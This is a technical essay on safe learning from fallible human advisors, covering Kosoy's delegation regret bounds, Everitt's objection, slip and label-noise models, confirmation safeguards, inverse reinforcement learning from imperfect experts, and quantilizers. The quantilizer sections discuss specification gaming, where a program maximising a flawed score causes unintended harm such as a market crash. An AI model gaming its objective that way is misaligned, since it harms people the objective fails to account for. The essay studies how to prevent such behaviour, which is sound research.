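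The learner delegates only when every action has an average loss of at least T^(−s)/β. No action is then good under all the surviving hypotheses, so those hypotheses predict different advisor behavior, and the learner gains information by watching the advisor. Kosoy proves that each delegation yields information of at least order β² times the square of this threshold, which is T^(−2s). The learner's initial uncertainty is again ln N, so it delegates at most about T^(2s) times.

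**The balance.** The total loss from delegation is at most about T^(2s)/β. A higher s makes the learner more cautious, which reduces the loss from acting alone but increases the loss from delegating. With s = 1/4, the two losses are T^(3/4)/β and T^(1/2)/β, and with s = 1/2 they are T^(1/2)/β and T/β. They grow at the same rate when 1 − s = 2s, or s = 1/3, and both are then of order

T^(2/3)/β.

This tends to zero only if β grows faster than T^(2/3). The risk of dropping the true hypothesis adds at most (N − 1)/T^(1/3), which shrinks as T grows, regardless of what the advisor does.

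The three-action example shows what the threshold means in practice. Suppose the learner has worked out which action is fatal but isn't sure which of the other two is good and which is idle. Idling for one round loses 1/T of the total. If the learner has a favourite and a probability q of being wrong about it, its average loss from taking the favourite is q/T. It stops asking when this falls below T^(−1/3)/β, or equivalently when

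q < T^(2/3)/β.

Once the learner stops asking, it learns nothing more because it doesn't see rewards, so if it has picked the idle action, it will idle until the end. If T^(2/3)/β is above one half, the learner stops asking while the odds are still even and has an even chance of wasting the entire run.

If β = 0.1T and the horizon is a million rounds, the learner stops delegating once its doubt falls below 10%. This takes about 350 delegations because the advisor idles almost as often as it takes the good action. Over a million rounds, these delegations reduce the total reward very little, but the learner then has a nearly 10% chance of idling through the remaining rounds. With a horizon of a billion rounds, the threshold is 1%.

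Kosoy's general bound is much looser than this calculation. With three actions, the six ways of assigning them to good, idle and fatal, and the same β, the bound on the average loss stays above 1 until the horizon reaches about 46 billion rounds. The post also doesn't show that 2/3 is the lowest possible exponent. A learner built for the three-action example could tell the good action from the idle one after roughly (T/β)² delegations, each losing about half a round's reward. It would succeed even if β grew only slightly faster than the square root of T.

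### Everitt's objection

The reader whose question prompted the three-action example was Tom Everitt, an AI safety researcher. In the comments on *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, he argued that the result seemed to be impossible:

- The learner avoids traps mainly by delegating to an advisor who usually, but not always, picks the better action.
- Such an advisor takes any action with a finite cost with some positive probability, and the cost of a trap is finite.
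- The learner therefore has a positive probability of falling into a trap, where it loses reward at every later step.
- Its regret must then grow in proportion to T.

Kosoy agreed that if a single policy runs forever and has a probability p of entering a trap, its regret over a horizon T is at least of order pT. But in the theorem, each horizon T has its own learner and its own advisor, with rate β(T), and the probability p(T) of entering a trap tends to zero as T grows. The product p(T) × T then grows more slowly than T, so regret is sublinear. The condition on β requires the advisor's chance of a fatal error to fall faster than e^(−T^(2/3)), ignoring constant factors in the exponent. At a horizon of 1,000, e^(−T^(2/3)) is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

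The reply answers the mathematical objection because Everitt's argument and the theorem concern different limits. Everitt kept the people and the program the same and let time run on, whereas Kosoy compares separate runs of different lengths, each with its own advisor. The theorem therefore describes a series of increasingly careful advisors. A hospital whose one pharmacist has a particular β gets only the bound for its own horizon, which may be too loose to be useful. For the same guarantee over a longer horizon, the hospital may need a more careful pharmacist.

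The learner also isn't guaranteed to be as cautious as the advisor. Kosoy has estimated the advisor's chance of an unsafe action at roughly e^(−β) per round, and the learner's at roughly T^(2/3)/β over the horizon. With a horizon of a million rounds and β = 0.1T, the advisor's chance is below 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰⁰, while the bound on the learner's is 10%. This is far from the limit on relative risk that Cohen asked for. Nearly all the risk the theorem allows comes from the learner acting on its own judgement.

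### The choice of units

Whether one person could be every advisor in the series depends on the units in which that person weighs costs. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the advisor's probabilities unchanged, so only the product of β and the size of the rewards affects behaviour. Pitis concludes that any claim about the right value of β is "vacuous without fixing the reward scale".

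In the first section, idling lost 1 round of reward and the trap lost 100. In Kosoy's units, the whole horizon is worth 1, so idling loses 1/T and a trap loses about 1 however long the horizon is. An advisor with a sensitivity of b per round of reward has β = bT in these units.

If the advisor from the first section keeps b = 0.1 as the horizon grows, the advisor becomes more careful about traps, because a trap loses more rounds at a longer horizon. In Kosoy's units β is 0.1T, which grows faster than T^(2/3), so the theorem applies. Kosoy makes a similar observation about environments where the reward depends only on the latest action and observation. In these environments, an advisor who applies a constant rate to the next reward has a β proportional to T, which also grows faster than the theorem requires.

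Now suppose that β stays at 10 whatever the horizon. At a horizon of 100 this is the same advisor as before, because 0.1 × 100 = 10. This advisor judges each loss as a share of everything at stake. The loss from the trap is always about 1, so a longer horizon doesn't make the advisor more careful about it, while each idle round matters less. The table compares the two advisors. The "Delegations" columns give the average number of delegations the learner needs to become 90% sure which action is good and which is idle.

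| Horizon T | Fatal, b = 0.1 | Delegations, b = 0.1 | Fatal, β = 10 | Delegations, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0024% | 350 | 0.0024% | 350 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 350 | 0.0023% | 35,000 |
| 10,000 | below 10⁻⁴³⁰ | 350 | 0.0023% | 3.5 million |
| 1,000,000 | below 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰⁰ | 350 | 0.0023% | 35 billion |

With 100 rounds, neither advisor can teach the learner in time. With 1,000 rounds or more, the first advisor can, with almost no risk of a fatal error, but the second never can. With β fixed at 10 and 10,000 rounds, the learner would need 350 times as many delegations as there are rounds. If it delegated in every round, it would idle about half the time and have a 20% chance of falling into the trap. Over a million rounds, it would almost certainly fall into the trap, as Everitt's argument predicts.

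The theorem also covers advisors between these extremes. Since β = bT, the condition requires b to fall more slowly than T^(−1/3). If the horizon becomes 1,000 times longer, the advisor's sensitivity to a single round's reward can fall almost tenfold. The theorem therefore allows an advisor to care somewhat less about each round when there are more of them, as long as the advisor becomes much more careful about traps.

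For small errors, a fixed b is quite plausible. A pharmacist's care over one prescription probably doesn't depend on how many more there will be before retirement. A fixed b is less plausible for traps. A climber with 60 years to live has twice as much to lose in a fall as one with 30, so a fixed b implies that the first climber's chance of a fatal mistake is the square of the second's already tiny chance, apart from a constant factor. If both climbers regard death as the worst possible outcome, they may be equally careful, and a fixed β describes them better. Laboratory studies of how error rates change with the stakes are relevant, but they can't test stakes this high.

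Even an advisor who weighs costs as the theorem requires would have to carry out every decision almost perfectly. At a horizon of only 1,000 rounds, an advisor with b = 0.1 makes a fatal error about twice in 10⁴⁴ delegations. A person reaching for a safe switch is far more likely than that to accidentally hit the one next to it, however much they care about the consequences.

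## Slips ignore the stakes

A pilot who means to raise the flaps may raise the landing gear by reaching for the wrong lever, not by misjudging the consequences. The pilot might make this slip just as often if the wrong lever controlled the cabin lights. In the epsilon-greedy model, every error is a slip of this kind.

Researchers who train AI systems on human judgements often add slips like these to the Boltzmann model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. They predicted the answers with the Boltzmann formula, but assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a rater's chance of error "doesn't decay to 0" as the difference between the clips grows. A random choice between two clips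 is wrong half the time, so the predicted error rate never falls below 5%. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that the 2017 paper doesn't explain the choice of 10%, and estimates the rate from data instead. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated human teachers, also combines Boltzmann choices with a separate chance that the answer is reversed by mistake.

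When an error would be very harmful, slips account for almost all the risk. In the three-action example, the Boltzmann advisor with β = 0.1 makes a fatal error 0.0024% of the time. If the same advisor also acts at random 3% of the time, the fatal error rate rises to just over 1%. Raising β without limit lowers it only to 1%, so it no longer matters how fast β grows with the horizon.

### The trembling hand

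Selten's test for equilibria relies on slips of this kind. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but some equilibria hold only if each player is certain what the other will do. The table shows a game with such an equilibrium, listing the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Down | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

Down and Right form an equilibrium, because neither player can get more than 2 by switching. Now suppose the column player means to play Right but slips to Left with probability e. The row player then expects 2 − e from Up and 2 − 2e from Down, so Up is better, however small e is. By the same reasoning, the column player does better with Left. Up and Left also form an equilibrium, and it remains one when slips are rare. *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (Selten, 1975) set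 out this test, and equilibria that pass it are now called trembling-hand perfect.

Selten's definition doesn't require slips that hurt the player more to be rarer, as Myerson's proper equilibrium does. In games with several moves, the natural version has players slip separately at each move, since a person is more likely to press one wrong button than to adopt a wrong plan by accident. This fits delegation, where each request gives the advisor a new chance to slip. But Selten lets the probability of a slip shrink towards zero, whereas a designer has to work with the advisor's actual slip rate.

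### Wrong labels

Learning theorists developed a similar model for programs that learn from examples labelled by a fallible teacher. In random classification noise, the teacher gets each label wrong independently with the same probability η. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrate it with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by studying travellers whose luggage colleagues have searched. Sometimes a search misses a smuggler's stash, or an ordinary traveller is carrying contraband that someone else hid. The theory requires η to be below one half, because at one half the labels contain no information, and above it they are wrong more often than right.

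Angluin and Laird's learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. If a rule is wrong about a fraction d of travellers, it disagrees with a label either when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong. This happens at a rate of

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The true rule disagrees with the labels at rate η. A bad rule that is wrong about a fraction d of travellers disagrees more often, by d(1 − 2η), so enough examples will expose it. Suppose the official has 1,000 candidate rules and wants to be 98% sure of finding one that is right about at least 80% of travellers. About 55 examples are enough if the labels are perfect. By Angluin and Laird's bound, 900 are enough if 10% of the labels are wrong, and 14,400 if 40% are.

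The same factor appears in a method for training language models on people's choices between two answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version that assumes each choice is reversed with constant probability ε. This version subtracts the expected effect of the reversed choices and divides by 1 − 2ε, so the correction is undefined when ε is one half.

A constant error rate is hard to believe, since some travellers are harder to judge than others. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise*, call it "commonly accepted to be unrealistic" and set out two looser models:

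- **Massart noise** lets the error rate η(x) vary with the question x, as long as it never exceeds a ceiling η below one half. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) gives an equivalent description, in which chance selects a fraction η of the labels and an adversary decides which of those to reverse.
- **Tsybakov noise** also allows error rates arbitrarily close to one half, provided such questions are rare. The share of questions with an error rate of at least 1/2 − t can be no more than A × t^(α/(1−α)). With A = 1 and α = 1/2, at most 10% of questions have an error rate of 40% or more, and at most 1% have a rate of 49% or more. As α falls, hard questions become more common, and the number of examples the learner needs grows exponentially with 1/α.

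In both models, the right answer is still more likely than the wrong one on every question. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) drops this assumption. If its method estimates that people probably got a comparison backwards, it can train towards the opposite of the recorded choice.

In all this work, a wrong label only slows learning, and the same is true of an expert's mistakes when a learner watches the expert act. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, find that a learner who sees the outcomes of an expert's choices still works out the best action, though more slowly, if the expert strays from it with a small probability. These mistakes don't harm the learner, because the expert bears the consequences.

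### What slips do to delegation

When the learner delegates, it bears the consequences of the advisor's mistakes. The epsilon-greedy advisor in the first section takes the good action 98% of the time and each of the other two 1% of the time. If the learner starts with no idea which action is good and sees the advisor take the same one twice, the probability that a different action is the good one falls to about 0.02%. But each delegation had a 1% chance of ending in the trap.

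Let p be the chance of a fatal slip on each delegation. If the slips are independent, the learner survives n delegations with probability (1 − p)^n. Kosoy's 2017 learner delegates on the order of T^(2/3) times, which is 10,000 times in a run of a million steps, ignoring constant factors. With one fatal slip per 1,000 delegations, its chance of survival is

0.999^10,000 ≈ e^(−10) ≈ 0.005%.

Two inequalities show when the risk disappears:

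1 − np ≤ (1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−np).

The first inequality holds because the chance of at least one fatal slip can't exceed the sum of the n separate chances. The second follows from 1 − p ≤ e^(−p). If np tends to zero, both outer expressions tend to 1, and so does the chance of survival. If np stays above some positive number c, the chance of survival stays below e^(−c). The learner's risk therefore vanishes exactly when np tends to zero. With T^(2/3) delegations, p would have to fall faster than T^(−2/3), but in this model it doesn't fall.

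| Horizon T | Delegations | Survival if p = 0.001 | Highest p for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 464 | 63% | 1 in 46,000 |
| 100,000 | 2,154 | 12% | 1 in 210,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.005% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Everitt's objection to the Boltzmann result is therefore correct for this advisor.

A better learning rule can reduce n, but it can't change p. In Kosoy's 2019 theorem, the number of delegations grows as T^(1/4). Ignoring constant factors, a learner that delegated at this rate would do so about 32 times in a million steps and have a 97% chance of surviving. But n would still grow with the horizon, and the chance of survival would drop below one half at about 230 billion steps. In Kosoy's two-state trap, the learner has to guess or delegate at the first step, so no rule can reduce its risk below p.

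Some designs delegate control for many steps at a time. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) hands control to a mentor at random moments and whenever the best outcome it can expect falls below a threshold. The random handovers last longer as the run goes on. For an epsilon-greedy mentor, a handover of 1,000 steps counts as 1,000 delegations. With p = 0.001, the mentor has a 37% chance of completing it without a fatal slip.

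### Asking before acting

If the advisor only reports advice, the learner can repeat a question before acting, as it did three times in the first section's example. Suppose there are two options, and the advisor names the wrong one 10% of the time, independently on each occasion. The learner asks 15 times and follows the majority. The chance that exactly j answers are wrong is

C(15, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(15−j),

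where C(15, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of 15. The majority is wrong if j is 8 or more. For j = 8, the formula gives 6,435 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁷, or 3.1 in 100,000. The cases from 9 to 15 add another 0.3, so the majority is wrong about 3 times in 100,000.

Over 10,000 decisions, that leaves a 29% chance of at least one wrong majority. With 23 answers per decision, the chance drops to about 0.5%. This advisor is wrong 100 times as often as the one in the table above, yet the one in the table almost certainly leads the learner into a trap over the same number of delegations.

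An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 covers the general case. Let g be the difference between the probability that the advisor names the right option and the probability that the advisor names the most popular wrong one. To compare the right option with any one rival, score each answer +1 if it names the right option, −1 if it names the rival and 0 otherwise. The expected score is at least g, and the rival can tie or win only if the average of k scores is zero or less. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of this is at most e^(−kg²/2). With m options there are m − 1 rivals, so the most common answer is wrong with probability at most

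(m − 1) × e^(−kg²/2).

With two options and an error rate of q, the gap g is 1 − 2q, the same factor that determines how many examples Angluin and Laird's learner needs. The bound is loose, since for 15 answers and a 10% error rate it gives 0.8%, about 240 times the exact figure. But it falls exponentially with the number of answers, so k only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of decisions. For this advisor, 15 more answers per decision can offset a hundredfold increase in the number of decisions. The learner can therefore make np tend to zero even though the advisor never improves.

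### When repetition works

The answers have to be independent, and people's answers may not be. Angluin and Slonim's *Randomly Fallible Teachers* contrasts two kinds of teacher. In a model by Sakakibara, each repetition of a question gives a new chance of a correct answer, so the learner can keep asking until it is confident. Other teachers don't know the answer, however often the learner asks. Angluin and Slonim's own learner has a teacher who always replies "I don't know" to a random subset of questions, and the learner fills the gaps by asking about related cases. It can do this because the teacher admits to not knowing, which a teacher who is confidently wrong every time would not do.

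For repetition to work, the right answer also has to be the most common one on every question, as it is under Massart noise. If the advisor is wrong 60% of the time on a question, taking the majority of 15 answers raises the error rate to 79%. This can happen even when the advisor's average error rate is low. For example, an advisor could be wrong 60% of the time on a tenth of the questions and about 4% of the time on the rest, for an average of 10%. Taking the majority of 15 answers would remove nearly all the errors on the other questions, but the overall error rate would only fall to 8%. Under Tsybakov noise, repetition eventually works on every question, but the advisor's answers to some questions are so close to a coin flip that the learner would need tens of thousands of them.

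A learner that can see outcomes can correct an advisor's consistent errors instead of repeating the question. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. A system that must use the forecast unchanged may decide it isn't worth buying, while one that subtracts the bias gets a good forecast. On four test datasets, the paper's method had lower costs than seven alternatives that used experts' answers unchanged. However, the method learns its corrections from its own mistakes, and the theory assumes that each mistake does limited harm and that buying an answer doesn't affect the outcome, neither of which is true of a fatal action under delegation.

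Finally, the learner needs enough time to ask. Christiano and colleagues' raters took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two clips. At 4 seconds an answer, 23 answers for each of 10,000 decisions would take about 256 hours. The learner can save time by stopping once one option is far enough ahead. If it waits for a lead of seven answers and the advisor has a 10% error rate, it needs about nine answers per decision on average, or 97 hours in total. The chance of any wrong decision among the 10,000 is then 0.2%. But no such rule helps a driver who has half a second to brake. Liaw and Plaut also note that a capable mentor may be too expensive, or unavailable, when a system operates on a large scale.

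Asking several people at once takes less time. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) pools the answers of 7, 11 or 15 simulated people, most of them with error rates between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study found among people giving this kind of feedback. If 15 people err independently, their majority is wrong about once in 8,000 decisions when each errs 12% of the time, and in about 15% of decisions when each errs 37% of the time. At the higher rate, around 400 people are enough, by Hoeffding's bound, to reduce the majority's error rate to one in a million.

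### Confirmation steps and undo windows

Many everyday safeguards work the same way. A confirmation step asks for the action a second time and carries it out only if the two answers match. If they differ, the advisor starts again. This is the stopping rule described above with a lead of two. With two options and a slip rate of 0.001, both answers are wrong about once in a million times, so the risk over 10,000 decisions is about 1%. The answers differ only about once in 500 decisions, so the extra safety requires little more than a second answer each time. The second answer has to be a fresh one, though, because a person who clicks "yes" by reflex is only repeating the first.

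An undo window delays the action so that someone can cancel it. Until the window closes, the action is in effect reported advice, even if the advisor thinks of it as done. Suppose the advisor makes a fatal slip once in 1,000 actions, and two independent checks each catch 90% of slips before the window closes. A fatal slip then gets through once in 100,000 actions, and the risk of at least one over 10,000 actions is about 10%. The delay must be harmless, which it isn't if a catastrophe is already under way, and some actions can't wait at all. A surgeon can't undo a cut, though they can confirm beforehand which kidney to remove.

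These safeguards change neither the learning rule nor the advisor. In the million-step example, a designer who improved the rule until it needed 100 delegations instead of 10,000 would raise the learner's chance of survival from 0.005% to 90%. Keeping the original rule and adding a confirmation step to all 10,000 delegations would raise it to 99%. If people slip at a constant rate, the protocol for asking and acting keeps the learner safe, and the learning rule mainly determines how often the learner relies on that protocol. A safety proof for such an advisor therefore has to specify when an answer takes effect and who can still stop it.

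## Only a ceiling on the advisor's losses is known

A designer who assumes a boundedly suboptimal advisor assumes only that the advisor's expected loss is at most some number b (the first section called it δ). The model doesn't specify whether serious errors are rarer than minor ones, or whether errors come from slips or false beliefs. Similarly, an insurer can set a surgeon's premium using only an estimate of what her mistakes cost per operation, without knowing why she makes them. The same estimate could come from many small errors or from one disaster every few years.

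### From average loss to the risk of disaster

Even this limits how often the advisor can make a fatal error. Suppose a fatal error costs L. If we measure losses against the best available action, they can't be negative, so the advisor's other errors can only add to the total. Fatal errors alone contribute L × p(fatal), which gives

L × p(fatal) ≤ expected loss ≤ b, and therefore p(fatal) ≤ b/L.

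By Markov's inequality, the chance of a fatal error is at most b/L per decision, which is 0.48% with the first section's figures of b = 0.48 and L = 100. An advisor who never idles but makes a fatal error 0.48% of the time reaches this limit exactly, so a tighter bound requires a further assumption.

The argument fails if gains can offset losses. A trader who beats a market index by 1 on each of 99 days and trails it by 99 on the hundredth has an average loss of zero against the index. Applying the formula to that average would wrongly give the bad day a zero chance of happening.

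A ceiling on each decision gives a weak guarantee over many decisions. The risk over n decisions is at most nb/L, a bound that reaches 100% after about 208 decisions in this example. Lowering b strengthens the guarantee but requires an advisor that wastes much less time. The Boltzmann advisor in the first section idles nearly half the time and has a 0.24% risk of a fatal error over 100 decisions. For the ceiling alone to guarantee a risk that low, b would have to be 0.0024, and the advisor could idle only about once in 420 decisions. This requirement is so strict because the ceiling doesn't distinguish wasted time from disaster, so a ceiling low enough to keep disasters rare must also keep idling rare.

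If the ceiling covers a whole run, the number of decisions no longer matters. A run that contains a fatal error loses at least L, so if the expected loss over the run is at most B, the chance that it contains a fatal error is at most B/L. With B = 1 and L = 100, that is 1%. But a ceiling on the whole run is a much stronger assumption than a ceiling of b on each decision, which only limits the expected loss over n decisions to nb.

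A ceiling on the average over different situations is weaker than either. Suppose one situation comes up once in 210 decisions, and the advisor always makes a fatal error in it but is perfect everywhere else. The average loss is 100/210, about 0.476, which is under the ceiling of 0.48. But a learner delegates where its hypotheses disagree, not at random. If they disagree in the rare situation, the first delegation is fatal.

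Longer runs can still have a low risk, because falling into a trap also loses more reward when more time remains. Suppose a trap loses T rounds of reward and b stays at 0.48 rounds. Kosoy's 2017 learner delegates about 10,000 times in a million steps, ignoring constant factors, so its risk from delegation is at most 10,000 × 0.48/1,000,000, or 0.48%. This bound shrinks as T grows, because the number of delegations grows only as T^(2/3).

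Keeping b fixed as T grows assumes that people make fatal errors less often when more is at stake, because the chance of such an error must then fall at least as fast as 1/T. An advisor who follows the rule in van Damme and Weibull's example stays under such a ceiling, because the chance of a slip falls in proportion to 1/c when the loss c from a slip is large. An epsilon-greedy advisor doesn't, because the expected loss from a constant slip rate grows with T. If the ceiling is instead a fixed share of everything at stake, the limit on the chance of a fatal error stays the same as T grows.

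### Working out the costs from imperfect experts

The same inequality implies that an action the advisor takes with probability p has a loss of at most b/p. A learner that isn't given the losses can therefore learn something about them by watching the advisor.

In the three-action example, suppose the learner knows which action is good and that b = 0.48. The Boltzmann advisor idles 47.5% of the time, so the loss from idling is at most 1.01, close to the true figure of 1. The advisor takes the fatal action 0.0024% of the time, so the loss from that action is at most about 20,000, which is 200 times the true figure. The ceiling therefore gives a tight limit on the loss from common errors, a very loose limit for rare ones, and no limit for an action the advisor never takes.

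Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Even a perfect expert's behaviour is consistent with many reward functions, including one that rewards every action equally, because any behaviour would then be optimal. Some researchers therefore keep the entire feasible reward set, which contains every reward function consistent with what the expert does. For an expert who may be imperfect, these are the functions under which the expert loses at most b, with b = 0 for a perfect expert. Raising b never shrinks the set, and once b reaches the largest possible loss, the set contains every reward function and the demonstrations are useless.

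Observing an imperfect expert alongside a perfect one can further narrow the set of possible rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a racing team that can watch test drivers and promising young drivers as well as professionals. In the paper's simplest case, only one choice matters, and its two options have rewards r₁ and r₂, both between 0 and 1. The perfect expert takes the first option, which shows only that r₁ ≥ r₂. The imperfect expert takes the second, and if this expert's loss is known to be at most b, then r₁ − r₂ ≤ b.

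If we plot every pair of rewards as a point in a square, the perfect expert's choice leaves half of the square possible. Adding the imperfect expert's choice reduces this to 37.5% with b = 0.5 and 9.5% with b = 0.1. The imperfect expert adds nothing if b = 1 or if they copy the perfect expert. The most informative experts therefore choose differently from the perfect one but lose little.

For longer tasks, Poiani and colleagues derive a version of the b/p limit that also accounts for how often the expert visits each state. Their ceiling on the expert's losses must hold from every starting state, which rules out an expert who is disastrous only in rare situations. To use this extra information, the learner needs more demonstrations when the imperfect experts' actions are rare.

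### No perfect expert

Someone who needs an error model for a human advisor usually has no perfect expert to compare the advisor with. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, therefore start with several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared ceiling on its losses. They keep only the reward functions consistent with every demonstrator, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the remaining set but never enlarge it.

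They also show when a newcomer is certain to help. They scale the rewards for all combinations of state and action to add up to 1. Suppose earlier demonstrators have used 100 of these combinations, and the newcomer spends 20% of the time on others. A reward function that gives each of the original 100 a reward of 0.01 fits the earlier demonstrators perfectly, but under it the newcomer loses 20% of 0.01, or 0.002, per step. If the newcomer's ceiling is below 0.002, the learner can discard that function.

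Two theorems describe how close the remaining reward functions are to the true one. The first applies when the demonstrators' ceilings are low and some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The second needs no near-optimal demonstrator, but for every seriously wrong reward function, there must be a demonstrator whose loss nearly reaches the ceiling under a correct reward function and would exceed it under the wrong one, which rules the wrong one out.

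The ceilings therefore have to be almost exact for the second theorem to apply. A ceiling that is too high fails to rule out wrong reward functions, and one that is too low can rule out the right one. Kim and colleagues suggest that designers who don't know the ceilings start with loose ones and tighten them while monitoring performance. This is a reasonable way to tune a program, but it can't reveal a fatal error so rare that it never occurs in the data. Their ceilings also apply to an average over starting states, so a demonstrator could meet one and still act disastrously from a rare starting state.

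In the first experiment, the demonstrators crossed a 20 × 20 grid containing 20 portals, and each knew how to use only one portal. Truly optimal behaviour scored 0.389 below the best possible score under the reward learned from one demonstrator, and this shortfall shrank to 0.043 with 20 demonstrators. For a method that assumes Boltzmann-style choices, the shortfall shrank only from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and these demonstrators usually missed the portals.

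A second experiment trained a small language model on five demonstrators, each competent with only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned scores ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The Boltzmann-style method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study how well a learner can do with a reward inferred from an imperfect expert. The learner chooses the environments in which the expert demonstrates a task. For example, a robotics lab might change the weight of the objects a person handles. The learner then uses the inferred reward to plan in each environment.

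A lemma in Villin and colleagues' paper bounds the learned reward's loss, up to constant factors, by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the learner sees more demonstrations in well-chosen environments. The second is the expert's own loss in the worst of the available environments, and "no amount of demonstrations removes this bias". The learned reward therefore transfers about as well as the expert performs. But besides a ceiling on the expert's loss, the lemma also assumes that the expert makes Boltzmann-style choices for some reward function close to the true one.

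### Quantilizers

A learner that plans with an inferred reward may choose an action no expert has taken, and the ceiling doesn't limit the losses from such an action. Quantilization, which Kosoy hoped to use to relax the sane-advisor condition, avoids this by restricting the learner to things the advisor might do. Jessica Taylor introduced the method in a 2015 paper, which MIRI announced with an example about the stock market. A program that maximises its winnings may cause a crash, because its objective doesn't account for crashes. Human traders rarely do anything that would cause one, so their behaviour contains information that the objective lacks.

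A quantilizer makes a decision as follows:

1. It starts with the probability D(a) that the advisor would take each action a.
2. It ranks the actions by its own estimate of how good they are.
3. It keeps the highest-ranked actions until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q, and if necessary counts only part of the last one.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to the probabilities it kept.

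Step 4 divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1 again. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the advisor. If C(a) is any cost that is never negative, then

expected cost for the learner ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × C(a) = (1/q) × expected cost for the advisor.

The learner doesn't need to know anything about C. If the advisor's expected loss is at most b, the learner's expected loss is at most b/q, and its chance of a fatal error is at most b/(qL).

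With q = 0.5, a quantilizer based on the Boltzmann advisor keeps the half of the advisor's action probability that it ranks highest. If the quantilizer ranks the three actions correctly, that half consists entirely of the good action, so it never idles. If it mistakenly ranks the fatal action first, it takes that action 0.0048% of the time, twice as often as the advisor. With the same mistaken ranking, a learner that always took its top-ranked action would take the fatal action every time.

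A smaller q gives the learner more freedom and less protection. If the advisor has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error and q = 0.001, the quantilizer's chance of that error is at most one in a thousand per decision. The chance reaches that limit if the quantilizer ranks the fatal action among the very best, and is zero if it ranks the action low enough.

Taylor also proved that no other method has a better guarantee when the only information about hidden losses is a ceiling on the advisor's average. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the argument. Suppose the ceiling is 1 and the advisor takes some action one time in a million. That action could have a hidden loss of a million, and a learner that always takes it would lose the full million. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 takes it at most one time in a thousand, so its expected loss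 is at most 1,000. Any method that raises some action's probability by a larger factor risks a larger expected loss, because the hidden loss could fall entirely on that action.

The best q depends on how much the learner gains by being selective. For example, suppose the advisor's possible actions have estimated values spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the advisor's expected hidden cost is at most 0.5. The best fraction q has an average estimated value of 100 − 50q, so the learner is sure of an expected value of at least

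100 − 50q − 0.5/q.

Imitating the advisor (q = 1) guarantees 49.5, and so does q = 0.01. The best choice is q = 0.1, which guarantees 90. If the ceiling were 50 instead of 0.5, imitation would be best.

The online post *when to use quantilization* gives an intuitive reason to expect a low ceiling. A teacher may forget to mention a danger in the instructions, but is unlikely to omit a mistake they often make themselves. The post also considers hidden benefits. Suppose 1% of the advisor's actions have a hidden benefit of a million and another 1% have a hidden loss of a million, so the hidden effects average zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 might keep only the harmful actions and lose a million every time. If hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

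Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the score given to the program was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In one, the program scored points for moving a car to the right, although the aim was to reach the finish quickly. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better on the real objective than programs trained to maximise the flawed score. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation at controlling a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theory gave any guarantee.

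### Risk over many decisions

The main objection to quantilizers is that most tasks involve more than one decision. In the one-in-a-million example, the advisor has a 0.1% chance of making a fatal error in 1,000 decisions. A quantilizer that runs a one-in-a-thousand risk on each decision has a 63% chance of making one over the same 1,000 decisions.

The risk grows further when harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose three unusual actions in a row cause a disaster, and the advisor takes each one time in a thousand. The advisor's chance of taking all three is one in a billion. But a quantilizer with q = 0.001 that ranks each action first will take each with certainty, since 0.001/0.001 = 1. The factor of 1/q applies to every decision, so three decisions can multiply a risk by a billion. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

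Kosoy's proposal for relaxing the sane-advisor condition avoids this by limiting complete courses of action instead of single decisions. With q = 0.1, the advisor's 0.1% risk over 1,000 decisions then becomes at most 1%. But the learner soon reaches the limit. Each time it always takes an option that the advisor takes half the time, it doubles the ratio of its own probability of following that course of action to the advisor's. Three such choices raise the ratio to eight, and a fourth would raise it to 16, above the limit of ten.

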